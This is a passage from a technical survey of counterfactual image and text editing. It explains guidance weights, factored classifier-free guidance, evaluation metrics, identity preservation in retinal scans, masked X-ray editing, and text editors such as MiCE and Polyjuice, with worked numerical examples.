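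Some earlier methods inverted the photograph without giving the network its attributes. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, argue for including them, because a perfect network would then return exactly the same photograph if no attribute changed. Including them also fits the idea of abduction, since the noise should hold what the attributes don't explain, such as the shape of the nose or the pattern on the wallpaper.

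In practice, the network predicts the noise from the cleaner of two neighbouring pictures when adding noise, and from the noisier one when removing it. The two predictions differ slightly, and the differences add up over the steps, though taking many small steps helps. As a further safeguard, Rasal and colleagues add an encoder that summarises the photograph in a short code, which the network receives at every step of denoising.

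### One weight for all attributes

Changing the label alone often produces a faint smile or none. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, the program sometimes blanks out all the attributes, so that the network also learns to predict noise without them. During denoising, the network makes both predictions, and guidance stretches the difference between them:

ε_guided = ε(no attributes) + ω · [ε(attributes) − ε(no attributes)].

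A weight ω of 1 leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged. If the network predicts 1.0 for our pixel without attributes and 0.9 with them, a weight of 3 gives 1.0 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.7, and the pixel ends at 0.9 instead of 0.63.

The weight stretches the effect of every attribute, including those that the editor left alone. In terms of probabilities, guidance steers the picture x towards a distribution proportional to

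p(x) · p(attributes | x)^ω.

Suppose an editor asks only to add a smile to a young person's face, and the person should stay young. Two possible edited faces are equally common and have the same smile, but one looks younger, so the label "young" is four times as likely for it. At a weight of 1, the model is 4 times as likely to produce the younger-looking face as the other. At a weight of 3, it is 4³ = 64 times as likely. The higher weight therefore strongly favors faces that look unmistakably young, which the editor didn't ask for.

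Editing one attribute of an image can also change others. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) calls this attribute amplification. In one of its examples, a person edited to smile also looks older and gains glasses. In another, an edit to breast density in a mammogram also adds circular skin markers.

### A weight for each group

Xia and colleagues' remedy, also called Factored Classifier-Free Guidance (FCFG), gives different attributes different weights. A small network turns each attribute into its own block of 32 numbers, and the diffusion model receives the blocks side by side. Zeros in one block blank out that attribute and leave the others in place. The attributes fall into groups, and the guided prediction becomes

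ε_FCFG = ε(no attributes) + Σₘ ωₘ · [ε(group m only) − ε(no attributes)].

Most edits use two groups of attributes. The affected group contains the changed attribute and everything that depends on it in the causal graph, and the invariant group contains the rest. With a weight of 3 for the affected group and 1.2 for the invariant group, the smile keeps its full weight, while the preference for the younger-looking face falls from 64:1 (4^3) to about 5:1 (4^1.2). If all attributes share one group, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance.

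Adding up the groups' effects separately is justified if the groups are independent given the noisy picture:

p(all attributes | xₜ) = Πₘ p(group m | xₜ).

Given the noisy picture, knowing the person's sex should reveal nothing more about their age. That is doubtful early in denoising, when the picture is almost pure noise and any correlation between sex and age in the training data still helps predict one from the other. In the face data that Xia and colleagues use, "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33. They attribute this to bias in the dataset and treat the two as independent, but the network was trained on that dataset. When the input is "not young" with sex blanked out, the correlation makes a man more likely, so a strong push towards old age may also make the face look more male.

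Xia and colleagues recommend putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group. But attributes in a group share a weight, so editing one can amplify another again.

The method needs three predictions per step instead of two. It also runs the network with only some attributes blanked out, whereas training blanked out either all of them or none. Xia and colleagues saw no systematic artefacts from this, but they expect more problems with many groups or high weights.

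### Faces, mammograms and chest X-rays

Xia and colleagues tested FCFG on 1,000 faces, 1,000 mammograms and 1,500 chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained a classifier to recognise the attributes and measured its AUC. This is the chance, in percent, that the classifier ranks a random picture that should have the attribute above a random one that should not. Guessing gives 50, and a perfect classifier gives 100. If the AUC for an unedited attribute rises after an edit, that attribute has become more obvious.

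The table shows changes in AUC compared with edits at a weight of 1. "One weight" means ordinary guidance with a weight of 3. FCFG uses a weight of 3 for the affected group and 1.2 for the rest. Effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| Edited attribute | Target, one weight | Target, FCFG | Others, one weight | Others, FCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face: smiling | +12.3 | +13.1 | male +3.0, young +11.7 | male −1.5, young −1.0 |
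| Face: male | +7.4 | +7.9 | smiling +11.6, young +10.4 | smiling +0.8, young −3.9 |
| Face: young | +15.4 | +25.3 | smiling +11.0, male +4.2 | smiling −0.8, male −5.7 |
| Mammogram: density | +34.4 | +35.2 | markers +5.3 | markers −1.3 |
| Mammogram: markers | +7.8 | +8.3 | density +7.3 | density +1.4 |
| X-ray: sex | +7.5 | +7.6 | race +17.3, effusion +10.7 | race −1.1, effusion +0.6 |
| X-ray: race | +24.7 | +27.3 | sex +4.7, effusion +9.0 | sex −1.1, effusion +1.3 |
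| X-ray: effusion | +17.8 | +18.8 | sex +5.3, race +15.5 | sex +0.6, race +1.0 |

With a single weight, editing a smile made age more obvious by almost as much as it did the smile. Editing sex in the X-rays raised the score for race more than twice as much as the score for sex. FCFG did at least as well on the target attribute in every row and kept nearly all changes to other attributes within 1.5 points.

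The two exceptions are age when the edit changes sex, and sex when the edit changes age. These are the correlated attributes for which the independence assumption looked doubtful. Their scores fell, which means the referee recognised them less well. That is also an off-target change, although one of the paper's summary tables marks lower numbers as always better.

A higher weight for the invariant group can offset such losses. When Xia and colleagues edited age at a weight of 2.5, the score for "male" fell by 9.8 points at an invariant weight of 1.0 and by 3.8 at 1.2, but rose by 0.7 at 1.5. For smile edits, though, an invariant weight of 1.5 raised the score for "young" by 4 points. No single setting suits every edit, and they choose the weights by trial.

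A change of zero is also not quite the ideal, because the edits at a weight of 1 are themselves imperfect. On real X-rays, the referee recognises race with an AUC of 86.4. After sex edits at a weight of 1, it scored only 75.6, so the editing had already blurred whatever the referee relies on. A single weight of 3 took the score to 92.9, above the level for real X-rays, while FCFG left it at 74.5. FCFG prevents the exaggeration but doesn't repair the blurring. (The scores for real and edited X-rays probably come from different samples, so small gaps between them mean little.)

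Xia and colleagues also compare FCFG with older methods on X-rays. They report that ordinary guidance changed the unedited attributes by an average of 10.7 points for sex edits and 5.3 for effusion edits. But each figure matches the change in a single attribute and leaves out race, which changed most. The true averages would be 14.0 and 10.4, so FCFG's advantage over ordinary guidance is larger than their comparison suggests.

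FCFG takes the labels and the causal graph as given and doesn't discover which attributes depend on which. If the graph is wrong, an attribute can end up in the wrong group, and FCFG will then preserve it when it should have changed or strengthen it when it should have stayed the same.

### Tests that a model can pass by doing nothing

Composition and reversibility, introduced with effectiveness in the opening section, are easy to compute because they compare an image only with versions of itself. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* scores composition as the distance between the original image and the result of an edit that should change nothing. It scores reversibility as the distance between the original and the result of an edit followed by its reversal. It uses a referee model to score effectiveness.

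Monteiro and colleagues tried these scores on handwritten digits in various colours. They included two deliberately useless editors, one that returns the original image and one that ignores the original and draws a new digit from the requested attributes. The third row is for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code.

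| Editor | Composition distance | Reversibility distance | Correct digit after a digit edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the original | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| VAE | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |

The first editor has perfect distances but gets the digit right only about as often as chance. The second does well only on effectiveness. After ten edits in a row that should have changed nothing, the VAE's distance from the original image had grown from 6.0 to 17.4, almost as far as a newly drawn digit.

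The same conflict arises with less extreme editors. Monteiro and colleagues edited faces using a VAE with 42 layers of codes. When the model inferred all 42 layers from the photograph, the composition distance was 3.7 and the F1 score for smiling was 0.85. Inferring only eight raised the F1 score to 0.93 but increased the distance to 20.9.

Guidance involves the same trade-off. In Xia and colleagues' smile edits, the average pixel error after making and reversing an edit was 0.113 at a guidance weight of 1 and 0.263 at a weight of 3. FCFG's error at its strongest setting was 0.177. Comparing the methods at equal effectiveness is fairer, because a weak edit is easier to reverse. To reach an AUC of about 97 for smiling, ordinary guidance needed a weight of 1.7 and had an error of 0.179. FCFG reached a similar AUC with weights of 2.0 and 1.2 and had an error of 0.146. At these settings, the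 score for "young" rose by 7.1 points under ordinary guidance and by 1.1 under FCFG.

Xia and colleagues don't report composition, which tests an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit has no affected attributes, so there is no natural way to split the groups, and without guidance the two methods are identical. The test would still be useful for ordinary guidance alone, because any exaggeration at a weight of 3 would be easy to see when nothing should change.

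Effectiveness has a different weakness, because a referee can learn the same false associations as the editor. Monteiro and colleagues trained referees on digits whose colour depended almost entirely on the digit. Accuracy at reading digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, and the average error in colour rose from 1.4% to 6.3% of the scale. The ranking of the editors barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring for comparing editors but less so for using the absolute scores.

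None of these scores directly measures whether an edited medical scan still shows the same patient. A later case describes a test of this on retinal scans. Reversibility also resembles a method in text editing, where researchers rewrite a text twice to cancel unwanted changes.

### The beard on a face changed to female

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) shows what goes wrong when an editor ignores causes. When such an editor changes a bearded man into a woman, the edited face still has the beard, and when it makes a bald man young, he stays bald. In the paper's causal graph, gender affects beards and age affects baldness, so a change to gender should remove the beard. FCFG would put the beard in the affected group for the same reason. But someone testing whether a classifier reacts to the rest of the face would want the beard to stay.

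Their benchmark compared three kinds of image generator on digits, faces and brain scans: a plain VAE, a hierarchical VAE (HVAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN). An HVAE stores codes at several levels of detail. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network, trained to separate real images from generated ones, classifies as real.

The HVAE did best in most of the comparisons. On faces, though, its edits at first didn't reflect the requested attributes, so Melistas and colleagues trained it further with attribute classifiers. It also failed when they raised the resolution from 64 to 256 pixels a side. They left out reversibility because some edits can't be undone, and left diffusion models for later because there was no straightforward way to infer the noise when several linked attributes affect the image.

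*Causal-Adapter* (2026) adds a trainable side network to Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained image generator, and leaves the generator unchanged. Each attribute gets a placeholder word in a prompt such as "a human is @ and \*", and the attribute's value shifts the numbers that represent the word. An extra training term keeps the placeholders distinct. Separate equations calculate the consequences of an edit, and DDIM inversion supplies the noise.

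The table compares it with two of the older models on the benchmark's faces. The first six rows are F1 scores out of 100. LPIPS uses the internal features of a neural network to measure how different two images look, in this case each photograph and its reconstruction. FID compares the overall statistics of the edited and real images. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | HVAE | GAN | Causal-Adapter |
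|---|---|---|---|
| Age after an age edit | 65.4 | 41.3 | 58.5 |
| Gender after a gender edit | 94.9 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Beard after a beard edit | 44.1 | 23.3 | 52.1 |
| Baldness after a baldness edit | 61.1 | 49.2 | 58.8 |
| Baldness after an age edit | 2.0 | 2.1 | 59.2 |
| Gender after a beard edit | 99.4 | 92.0 | 74.5 |
| Composition (LPIPS) | 0.122 | 0.276 | 0.017 |
| Realism (FID) | 35.7 | 27.9 | 8.2 |

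The largest gains are in reconstruction, realism and the effect of age on baldness, which the older models almost always got wrong. Some of the gain in realism probably comes from Stable Diffusion's much broader training. The HVAE still changes age and baldness better, though its extra training with classifiers may have specifically taught it to produce images that classifiers label as intended.

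The methods score similarly on minimality. The benchmark measures it with counterfactual latent divergence, which is low when an edited image has moved away from its old class but no further than necessary. *Causal-Adapter* scored 0.310 and the three older models scored between 0.299 and 0.305, with the plain VAE, which produces blurry images, scoring best. *Causal-Adapter*'s score improved to 0.301 when it confined its changes to the part of the face that the attribute concerns, for example changing gender without changing the hairstyle. This also improved realism but made every target edit slightly less effective.

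Causal-Adapter's low score for gender after a beard edit may reflect bias in the gender classifier rather than a serious off-target change. According to the graph, adding a beard to a woman should produce a woman with a beard. But the classifier was trained on photographs in which nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so it may label a perfectly edited face as male. In a smaller comparison, the researchers gave some of the faces to three general-purpose editors that take written instructions. After beard edits, the classifier gave the right answer for 50% of the images from Nano Banana 2, 44% from Flux.1-Kontext-Dev and 36% from Qwen-Image-Edit, against 48% from Causal-Adapter. All four editors may make bearded women look more masculine, but bias in the classifier used to score them is at least as likely an explanation.

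In that comparison, Causal-Adapter was the most successful at changing gender (100% correct, against 46% to 90% for the others) and age (72%, against 34% to 62%). It was slightly behind on beards and far behind on baldness, where it succeeded 40% of the time and the others 76% to 94%.

The benchmark also counts a higher score on an unedited attribute as better, whereas Xia and colleagues treat such a rise as amplification. The difference matters because *Causal-Adapter* uses one guidance weight for everything. In its tests on 400 validation images, raising the weight from 1 to 5 improved the age score after age edits from 42.0 to 63.4, but made the images somewhat less realistic. It also raised the age score after baldness edits, which should not change age, from 73.6 to 91.4. The benchmark would count this second rise as better preservation, but the faces may just look more obviously young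 or old. Comparing the edits with the referee's score on real photographs would help to distinguish preservation from amplification.

Like FCFG, the method normally starts from a known causal graph. On simple drawings of a lamp, a pendulum and its shadow, moving the lamp produced an average error in the shadow's length of 0.051 with the correct graph, 0.104 with a wrong one and 0.235 with none. On brain scans, the error in brain volume after an edit to it was 0.090 with the correct graph, 0.145 with a wrong one and 0.142 with none, so a wrong graph was no better than none. An extended version learned the graph from the data for the pendulum drawings. Learning the graph remains hard for faces and brain scans, because the data contain no record of what happened when someone changed one attribute.

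## Whether an edited retinal scan still shows the same patient

An eye doctor might use an edited scan to show a patient how their retina would look at a later stage of disease. The scan is only useful if it still shows that patient's retina. This is fairly easy to achieve on chest X-rays, because ribs, heart outline and lung shape differ so much between people that software can re-identify patients almost perfectly. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, optical coherence tomography, which uses light to show the retina in cross-section. The differences between people's scans are subtle, mainly the thickness of the retina's layers and the blood vessels.

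The dataset contains 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes from patients in Southampton with age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. Most patients had several scans over up to seven years. A vision-language model wrote a report on each scan. For each edit, the editor received an earlier scan and the report on a later one, and had to produce a scan that fits that report. The real later scan is one of many possible correct answers, and few other studies of edits have anything so close to the unobserved counterfactual.

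### Three ways to hold on to the original

All three editors start from the same medical diffusion model, fine-tuned on the retinal scans, but they use the original scan differently.

The simplest method is SDEdit, which Meng, He and colleagues (2021) designed to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures. It adds random noise to the original, up to a chosen level, and then removes the noise while following the new prompt, so the result keeps only what still showed through the noise. Unlike DDIM inversion, SDEdit draws fresh noise instead of calculating it from the picture, so it has no abduction step.

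Adding noise hides small details first. Suppose a retinal layer covers 400 pixels and a vessel covers 4, and both differ from their surroundings by 0.1 in brightness. At α = 0.64, the difference shrinks to 0.08, and every pixel gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaged over the layer, the noise falls to 0.6/√400 = 0.03, so the layer is still visible. Averaged over the vessel, it is 0.6/√4 = 0.3, enough to hide the vessel. The model then fills in a plausible vessel that need not match the patient's.

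*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) introduces an editing method that reuses attention maps. These maps record how much weight each part of the image gives to each word of the prompt at each denoising step. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the bear's pixels give most weight to "bear". The maps largely determine the image's layout. The method runs the model with the old prompt, saves the maps, and uses them for some of the steps when running the new prompt. Reusing them at every step can prevent the edit. For example, a bicycle that should become a car may remain a bicycle.

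The model must be able to reproduce a real scan before it can edit it this way. Plain DDIM inversion fails because strong guidance magnifies its small errors. In *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) first record the path from image to noise without extra guidance. They then adjust the numbers that represent the empty prompt, one step at a time, until guided denoising follows the same path back.

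InstructPix2Pix learns from pairs of images. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained it on more than 450,000 artificial before-and-after pairs with written instructions. Posada and colleagues used real pairs of scans from the same patient instead, so the model could learn what the disease changes and what it leaves alone. The model receives both the original image and the text, and each has its own guidance weight:

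ε_guided = ε(neither) + s_image · [ε(image) − ε(neither)] + s_text · [ε(image, text) − ε(image)].

Raising s_image keeps the result closer to the original, and raising s_text strengthens the edit.

### Checking whose eye it is

The main check uses a network that classifies whether two scans show the same eye, with an F1 score of 0.97. Posada and colleagues set its threshold so that it wrongly matches at most one in 1,000 pairs of different eyes. They then calculate how often it matches the edit to the original, counting only cases where it also matches the real later scan to the original. If it matches 90 of 100 real later scans, and 63 of the 90 corresponding edits, the result is 70%.

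The second classifier predicts the patient's sex, which the edit should not affect. It is much weaker than the first, with an F1 score of 0.71. Among cases where the real later scan gets the same prediction as the original, the edit's score is the share of edited scans that do too. A wrong prediction still counts if it is the same for both scans. Predictions can also agree by chance. If an editor replaced every eye with a stranger's, and the classifier called half of all eyes male, the predictions would still agree about 50% of the time.

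A third check compares the direction of the edit with the direction of the real change between the patient's original and later scans. A network converts each scan into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between "later scan minus original" and "edit minus original". If the real change is (3, 4), an edit that changes the numbers by (6, 8) scores 1, and one that changes them by (4, −3) scores 0. Posada and colleagues reason that a real change preserves identity, so an edit in the same direction should too. This is weaker evidence than the same-eye check because the network learned from medical images paired with text, and the text is more likely to describe a disease than to distinguish one patient's eye from another's.

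Four clinically trained readers each judged 240 pairs of scans without knowing which editor had produced them. There were 60 pairs for each editor and 60 pairs of real scans, and half of each set showed the same eye. The readers agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What the usual scores missed

The readers judged SDEdit's edits to show a different eye more often than the same one. The readers did about as well on edits from Prompt-to-Prompt and InstructPix2Pix as on real pairs. Across the checks, InstructPix2Pix preserved identity best and SDEdit worst, although all three editors produced realistic scans and were similarly successful at making the edits.

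Posada and colleagues chose each editor's settings twice, once by realism and editing success alone, and once by those two measures plus identity preservation. For SDEdit and Prompt-to-Prompt, including identity led to a weaker edit that preserved identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success. Some improvement in identity was inevitable because they selected for it, but the other two measures could have fallen much further. Since they didn't, the stronger edits had sacrificed identity for very little gain in realism or editing success. For InstructPix2Pix, the two choices barely differed.

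FID measures realism, and a classifier of disease stage measures whether the edit succeeded. Neither can detect the loss of a patient's identity, because neither requires the edited scan to resemble the original. An editor that generated a different person's retina at the right stage could score well on both.

Stronger edits preserved identity less well for all three editors, and even small edits could cause a large loss. SDEdit was the most sensitive to its strength setting, though the editors' scales aren't directly comparable. The F1 score for disease stage rose with edit strength in the 479 test cases (26%) that involved a change of stage. It stayed roughly flat across all test cases, but in the other 74%, returning the original image unchanged would already give the right stage.

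Pixel distance would not have revealed the problem either. Consider a scan of 100 × 100 pixels in which a vessel casts a dark stripe 3 pixels wide and 40 high, 0.4 darker than its surroundings. Moving the stripe elsewhere changes 240 pixels by 0.4, an average of 0.0096 over the whole scan. Adding a pocket of fluid that changes 600 pixels by 0.5 gives an average of 0.03, about three times as much. But disease could cause the fluid in the same eye, while the moved vessel may make the scan look like someone else's.

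### How far to trust the referees

The finding that the editors were similarly successful is less secure than the one about identity. The stage classifier's F1 score is only 0.57, and a weak classifier makes editors look more alike than they are. Suppose a classifier recognises the requested stage in 60% of the scans that show it and wrongly reports it in 20% of those that don't. An editor that succeeds 90% of the time would score 56% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20), and one that succeeds 70% of the time would score 48%, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as 8. Posada and colleagues also measured how well each edit matched its report, but that score comes from another learned model.

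The same-eye referee is much more accurate, but its accuracy was measured on real scans. It might reject an edited scan because of a trace left by the generator, or because it mistakes severe disease for a different eye. Requiring it to accept the real later scan guards against the second error, though mostly in cases where the stage didn't change. Both errors are less likely to explain the SDEdit rejections, because readers with clinical training also saw different eyes. But the paper reports the readers' result only for the SDEdit settings chosen without regard to identity. The evidence that the weaker setting fixes the problem comes from the automatic checks.

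### Confining the edit to a region

Another way to preserve the patient is to stop the editor from changing most of the image. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does this for chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the two often appear together in training data, and an editor prompted to remove the collapse may remove the drain too. RadEdit therefore uses two masks, applying the prompt inside the "edit" mask and restoring the original inside the "keep" mask after every step. The area outside both masks can adjust, which avoids visible seams at the edges.

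*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) describes InstructX2X, a model that uses the instruction to work out which region to edit. It predicts the noise with and without the instruction and maps where the two predictions differ. It then multiplies this map by a mask of where radiologists have marked the disease in other patients, and leaves the image unchanged wherever the result is below a threshold. For findings without such marks, the mask covers the whole image.

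The table shows results for chest X-rays. The scores for findings and race are AUCs, and the score for age is the correlation between predicted and true age, multiplied by 100. BiomedJourney is an earlier editor that also learned from pairs of scans.

| Images | Requested findings | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real later X-rays | 84.7 | 99.6 | 88.8 |
| RadEdit | 82.8 | 80.3 | 48.2 |
| BiomedJourney | 81.3 | 79.1 | 64.4 |
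| InstructX2X without the region limit | 83.5 | 96.2 | 82.0 |
| InstructX2X | 83.3 | 97.7 | 82.8 |

The region limit added only 1.5 points for race and 0.8 for age, and InstructX2X was already far ahead of the other editors without it. Training on real pairs probably helped, but BiomedJourney was trained on such pairs too. Min and colleagues also aligned the two X-rays in each pair and discarded poor matches, which left fewer shifts in body position for the model to learn.

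Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, separate two things that a mask can do. Their editor runs two denoising processes from the same noisy X-ray, one with the instruction and one without. At each of 50 steps, a learned gate M between 0 and 1 mixes them:

next state = M · (with instruction) + (1 − M) · (without instruction).

The gates from the last 25 steps also determine a final mask A, which copies the original back outside the edited region:

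final image = A · edit + (1 − A) · original.

The researchers tested the editor on 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings. A valid edit had to make the requested change, leave other findings and devices unchanged, and look realistic. They also ran three earlier editors themselves, including PRISM, which follows written prompts.

| Editor | Valid edits | Requested change made | Unrelated change |
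|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and final mask | 93.5% | 97.4% | 0.8% |
| Final mask only | 91.8% | 96.3% | 1.4% |
| RadEdit | 82.7% | 92.0% | 7.0% |
| InstructX2X | 79.1% | 92.8% | 8.0% |
| PRISM | 78.3% | 93.2% | 9.0% |

Two blinded readers judged 240 requests and found 224 valid edits with the gate, 220 with the final mask alone and 197 from RadEdit. The difference of four requests, or 1.7 percentage points, is too small to show that the gate helps, but the advantage over RadEdit is clear. InstructX2X did worse than RadEdit here, although it beat RadEdit on every score in its own paper, so the ranking depends on the test.

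Copying the original pixels back outside the mask reduced the average pixel error in protected regions from 0.0190 to 0.0075. Afaq and Raza defined those regions separately from the mask. Error measured outside the mask would have been zero even if the mask were in the wrong place.

Masks can also restrict attention instead of pixels. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses organ outlines to limit how far information spreads across the X-ray during denoising. This raised structural similarity to the original from 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 means identical.

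### Changes that affect the whole image

Posada and colleagues left masks out of their study because macular degeneration usually changes several layers across the retina, so a mask would have to cover nearly all of it. If A is 1 everywhere, the final image is just the edit. Layer thickness also helps to identify the patient, so the editor would have to change the region it should preserve. On a chest X-ray, by contrast, a mask around a small patch of disease leaves the ribs and most of the body's outline untouched.

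Chest X-rays have the same problem when the edit changes the patient's age or the direction the image was taken from. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edit such attributes without a mask and use classifiers to check the rest. After they changed the direction of view, the classifiers found the new view in 99.6% of images and the original sex in 94.8%, but the original status for fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. Three other methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2% on fluid, so some of these apparent changes may be classifier errors.

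## Masking words and filling them in again

A mask can confine an edit to part of a text, just as it can for an X-ray. The editor blanks out some words, and a language model fills the gaps with words that suit a different label. Wang and colleagues call this popular approach "identify and then generate".

Filling gaps in text raises two problems that don't arise with pixels or table columns. A text can gain or lose words anywhere, whereas an X-ray keeps the same number of pixels. A change in one place can also break the grammar or logic somewhere else. If "a dog is barking" becomes "three dogs", the verb has to become "are". If a review begins "a slow start, but" and an edit turns the praise that follows into a complaint, the "but" no longer makes sense. People make these repairs easily but slowly. Wang and colleagues cite a project in which writing and checking each edit by hand took four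 to five minutes and cost about 80 cents.

### Measuring the size and fluency of an edit

If we compared two texts position by position, one extra word at the start would shift all the others and make every word count as changed. The word-level edit distance from the opening section avoids this, because it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed. Take this invented review of 20 words:

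> A slow start, but the cast is wonderful, the jokes are sharp and the ending moved me to tears. 8/10

Changing "wonderful" to "far from wonderful" takes two insertions, so the distance is 2, or 0.10 after dividing by the length of the original. Changing it to "dreadful" takes one substitution, so the distance is 1, or 0.05 after dividing, even though "dreadful" is harsher.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use this distance together with a fluency score. They hide each word in turn and measure how badly T5, a language model trained to fill gaps, predicts it (the loss). The score is the average loss for the edited text divided by the average loss for the original. For example, a loss of 1.9 for the edited text and 2.0 for the original gives a score of 0.95. The ideal score is 1, and a score below 1 means the edit made the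 text more predictable, as correcting a typing error would.

### Training the editor

MiCE uses two models. One is the classifier to be explained, which stays fixed. The other is the editor, a copy of T5 that learns to fill gaps to suit a given label:

1. Take a text from the classifier's training data, with either its true label or the label the classifier predicts.
2. For each word, compute the gradient of that label's score with respect to the numbers that represent the word, and add up the absolute values. A word with gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.8.
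3. Mask between 20% and 55% of the words, starting with the highest totals.
4. Give T5 the label and the masked text, and train it to restore the missing words.

In a film review, most of the masked words express an opinion. T5 often cannot predict them without the label, so it learns to use the label.

### Searching for the smallest mask

To edit a positive review, MiCE puts the label "negative" in front of it and looks for the smallest mask that lets the editor flip the prediction. It tries four mask sizes between 0% and 55%, and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps at each size. The next mask is smaller if any of the 15 flips the prediction, and larger if none does.

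Here is how the search might go for the review above, if each word counts as one unit and we round down.

| Share masked | Words masked | Changes in the best candidate | Prediction | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | 5 | but → and, wonderful → awful, sharp → stale, moved → bored, 8/10 → 2/10 | negative | 0.25 |
| 13.8% | 2 | wonderful → dreadful, 8/10 → 3/10 | negative | 0.10 |
| 6.9% | 1 | 8/10 → 3/10 | negative | 0.05 |
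| 3.4% | 0 | none | positive | 0 |

If none of the 60 candidates had flipped the prediction, MiCE would have kept the three with the highest probability of "negative" and repeated the search on each, for up to three rounds. This is a beam search, which develops a few promising candidates at a time instead of just one. Here the first round succeeds, and the smallest successful edit changes only the rating, so the review gives 3/10 to a film with a wonderful cast and sharp jokes. The five-word edit, which also changes "but" to "and", reads like a real bad review.

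On 5,000 film reviews from the IMDB website, MiCE flipped every prediction and changed an average of 17.3% of the words. An untrained T5 flipped 99.5% of the predictions but changed 36.0% of the words, so the training mainly makes the edits smaller. Masking random words during training, instead of those with high gradients, raised the share of words changed from 17.3% to 25.7%. A flip is easy to find among dozens of candidates per review, so the flip rate is a weak measure of the editor's quality.

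The fluency score was 0.981, close to the ideal, but the model that computes it is the untrained version of the editor, so the score may be biased towards the kind of words T5 tends to write.

MiCE doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to flip the prediction. Undoing changes one at a time, as DiCE does with numbers, would remove some of the excess, but restoring a single original word can leave a sentence ungrammatical.

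### Flips that leave the meaning alone

The one-word edit in the table follows a published example. In a review that praises a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and calls it fun, MiCE changed only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative.

To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues searched the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review for words that MiCE inserted or removed unusually often. When the target was "negative", the words it removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". Those it inserted included "awful", "disappointed", "1" and "4". The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the rating and could ignore the rest of the review.

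The edit from 7/10 to 4/10 is an excellent explanation of the classifier, because it exposes a flaw that a developer would want to know about, but it fails as a counterfactual review by someone who disliked the film. In the terms of the opening section, it has perfect validity and little effectiveness. A search for the smallest edit that flips the prediction will tend to find such shortcuts wherever they exist, because exploiting a quirk of the classifier takes fewer words than rewriting the reviewer's opinion.

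Comparing MiCE with people shows the same difference. Ross and colleagues compared their edits on 76 reviews that people had edited to reverse the true sentiment, where the human edits also flipped the classifier's prediction. The human edits were slightly smaller than MiCE's (0.149 against 0.179), but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people changed.

The editor can also make off-target changes, because it learns which words tend to accompany a label, whether or not they express it. If most negative restaurant reviews in the training data complain about slow service, the editor may add a complaint about the waiter when it fills a gap in a review of the food. MiCE's editor and classifier learn from the same data, so they are likely to pick up the same false associations.

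### Letting the user choose the change

Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) does not use a classifier. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with one of eight control codes for the type of change, such as negation, insertion, deletion or a change of quantity. The user supplies a sentence and can add a code and mark where the change should go. Given the negation code and "It is ___ great for kids", Polyjuice fills the gap with "not", whereas models trained without the codes wrote "also" or "fun and". A filter then removes edits that are much less probable than the original according to GPT-2.

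Since no classifier guides the edits, many of them keep the original label. Crowd workers judged that 40% to 63% of them did, depending on the task. This is useful here, though it would be a poor result for MiCE, because a classifier can also fail by not changing its prediction. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the prediction for "It is great for kids" stays positive when "kids" becomes "no one". MiCE would never return that edit, because it looks only for edits that flip the prediction.

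Such failures are hard for people to anticipate. Wu and colleagues asked 13 graduate students to study a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The students saw which words mattered most to each prediction and tested edits of their own. They then predicted how the classifier would respond to Polyjuice edits chosen to be surprising, and were wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. For example, changing "a friend who is in depression" to "a woman who is in depression" flipped the prediction, even though "friend" had a low importance score.

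Users can also filter Polyjuice's output for edits that flip a classifier's prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) treats this filtering as a way to explain the classifier but questions how well it works, since the classifier plays no part in writing the edits.

### Adjusting the numbers behind the words

A third approach, CLOSS, uses the gradient search that was applied to loan data. Pope and Fern (2021) present it in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*. It works in three steps.

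First, it treats the numbers that represent each word (the word's embedding, e) as if they were incomes and debts, and adjusts them to reduce

loss(f(e′), y′) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|.

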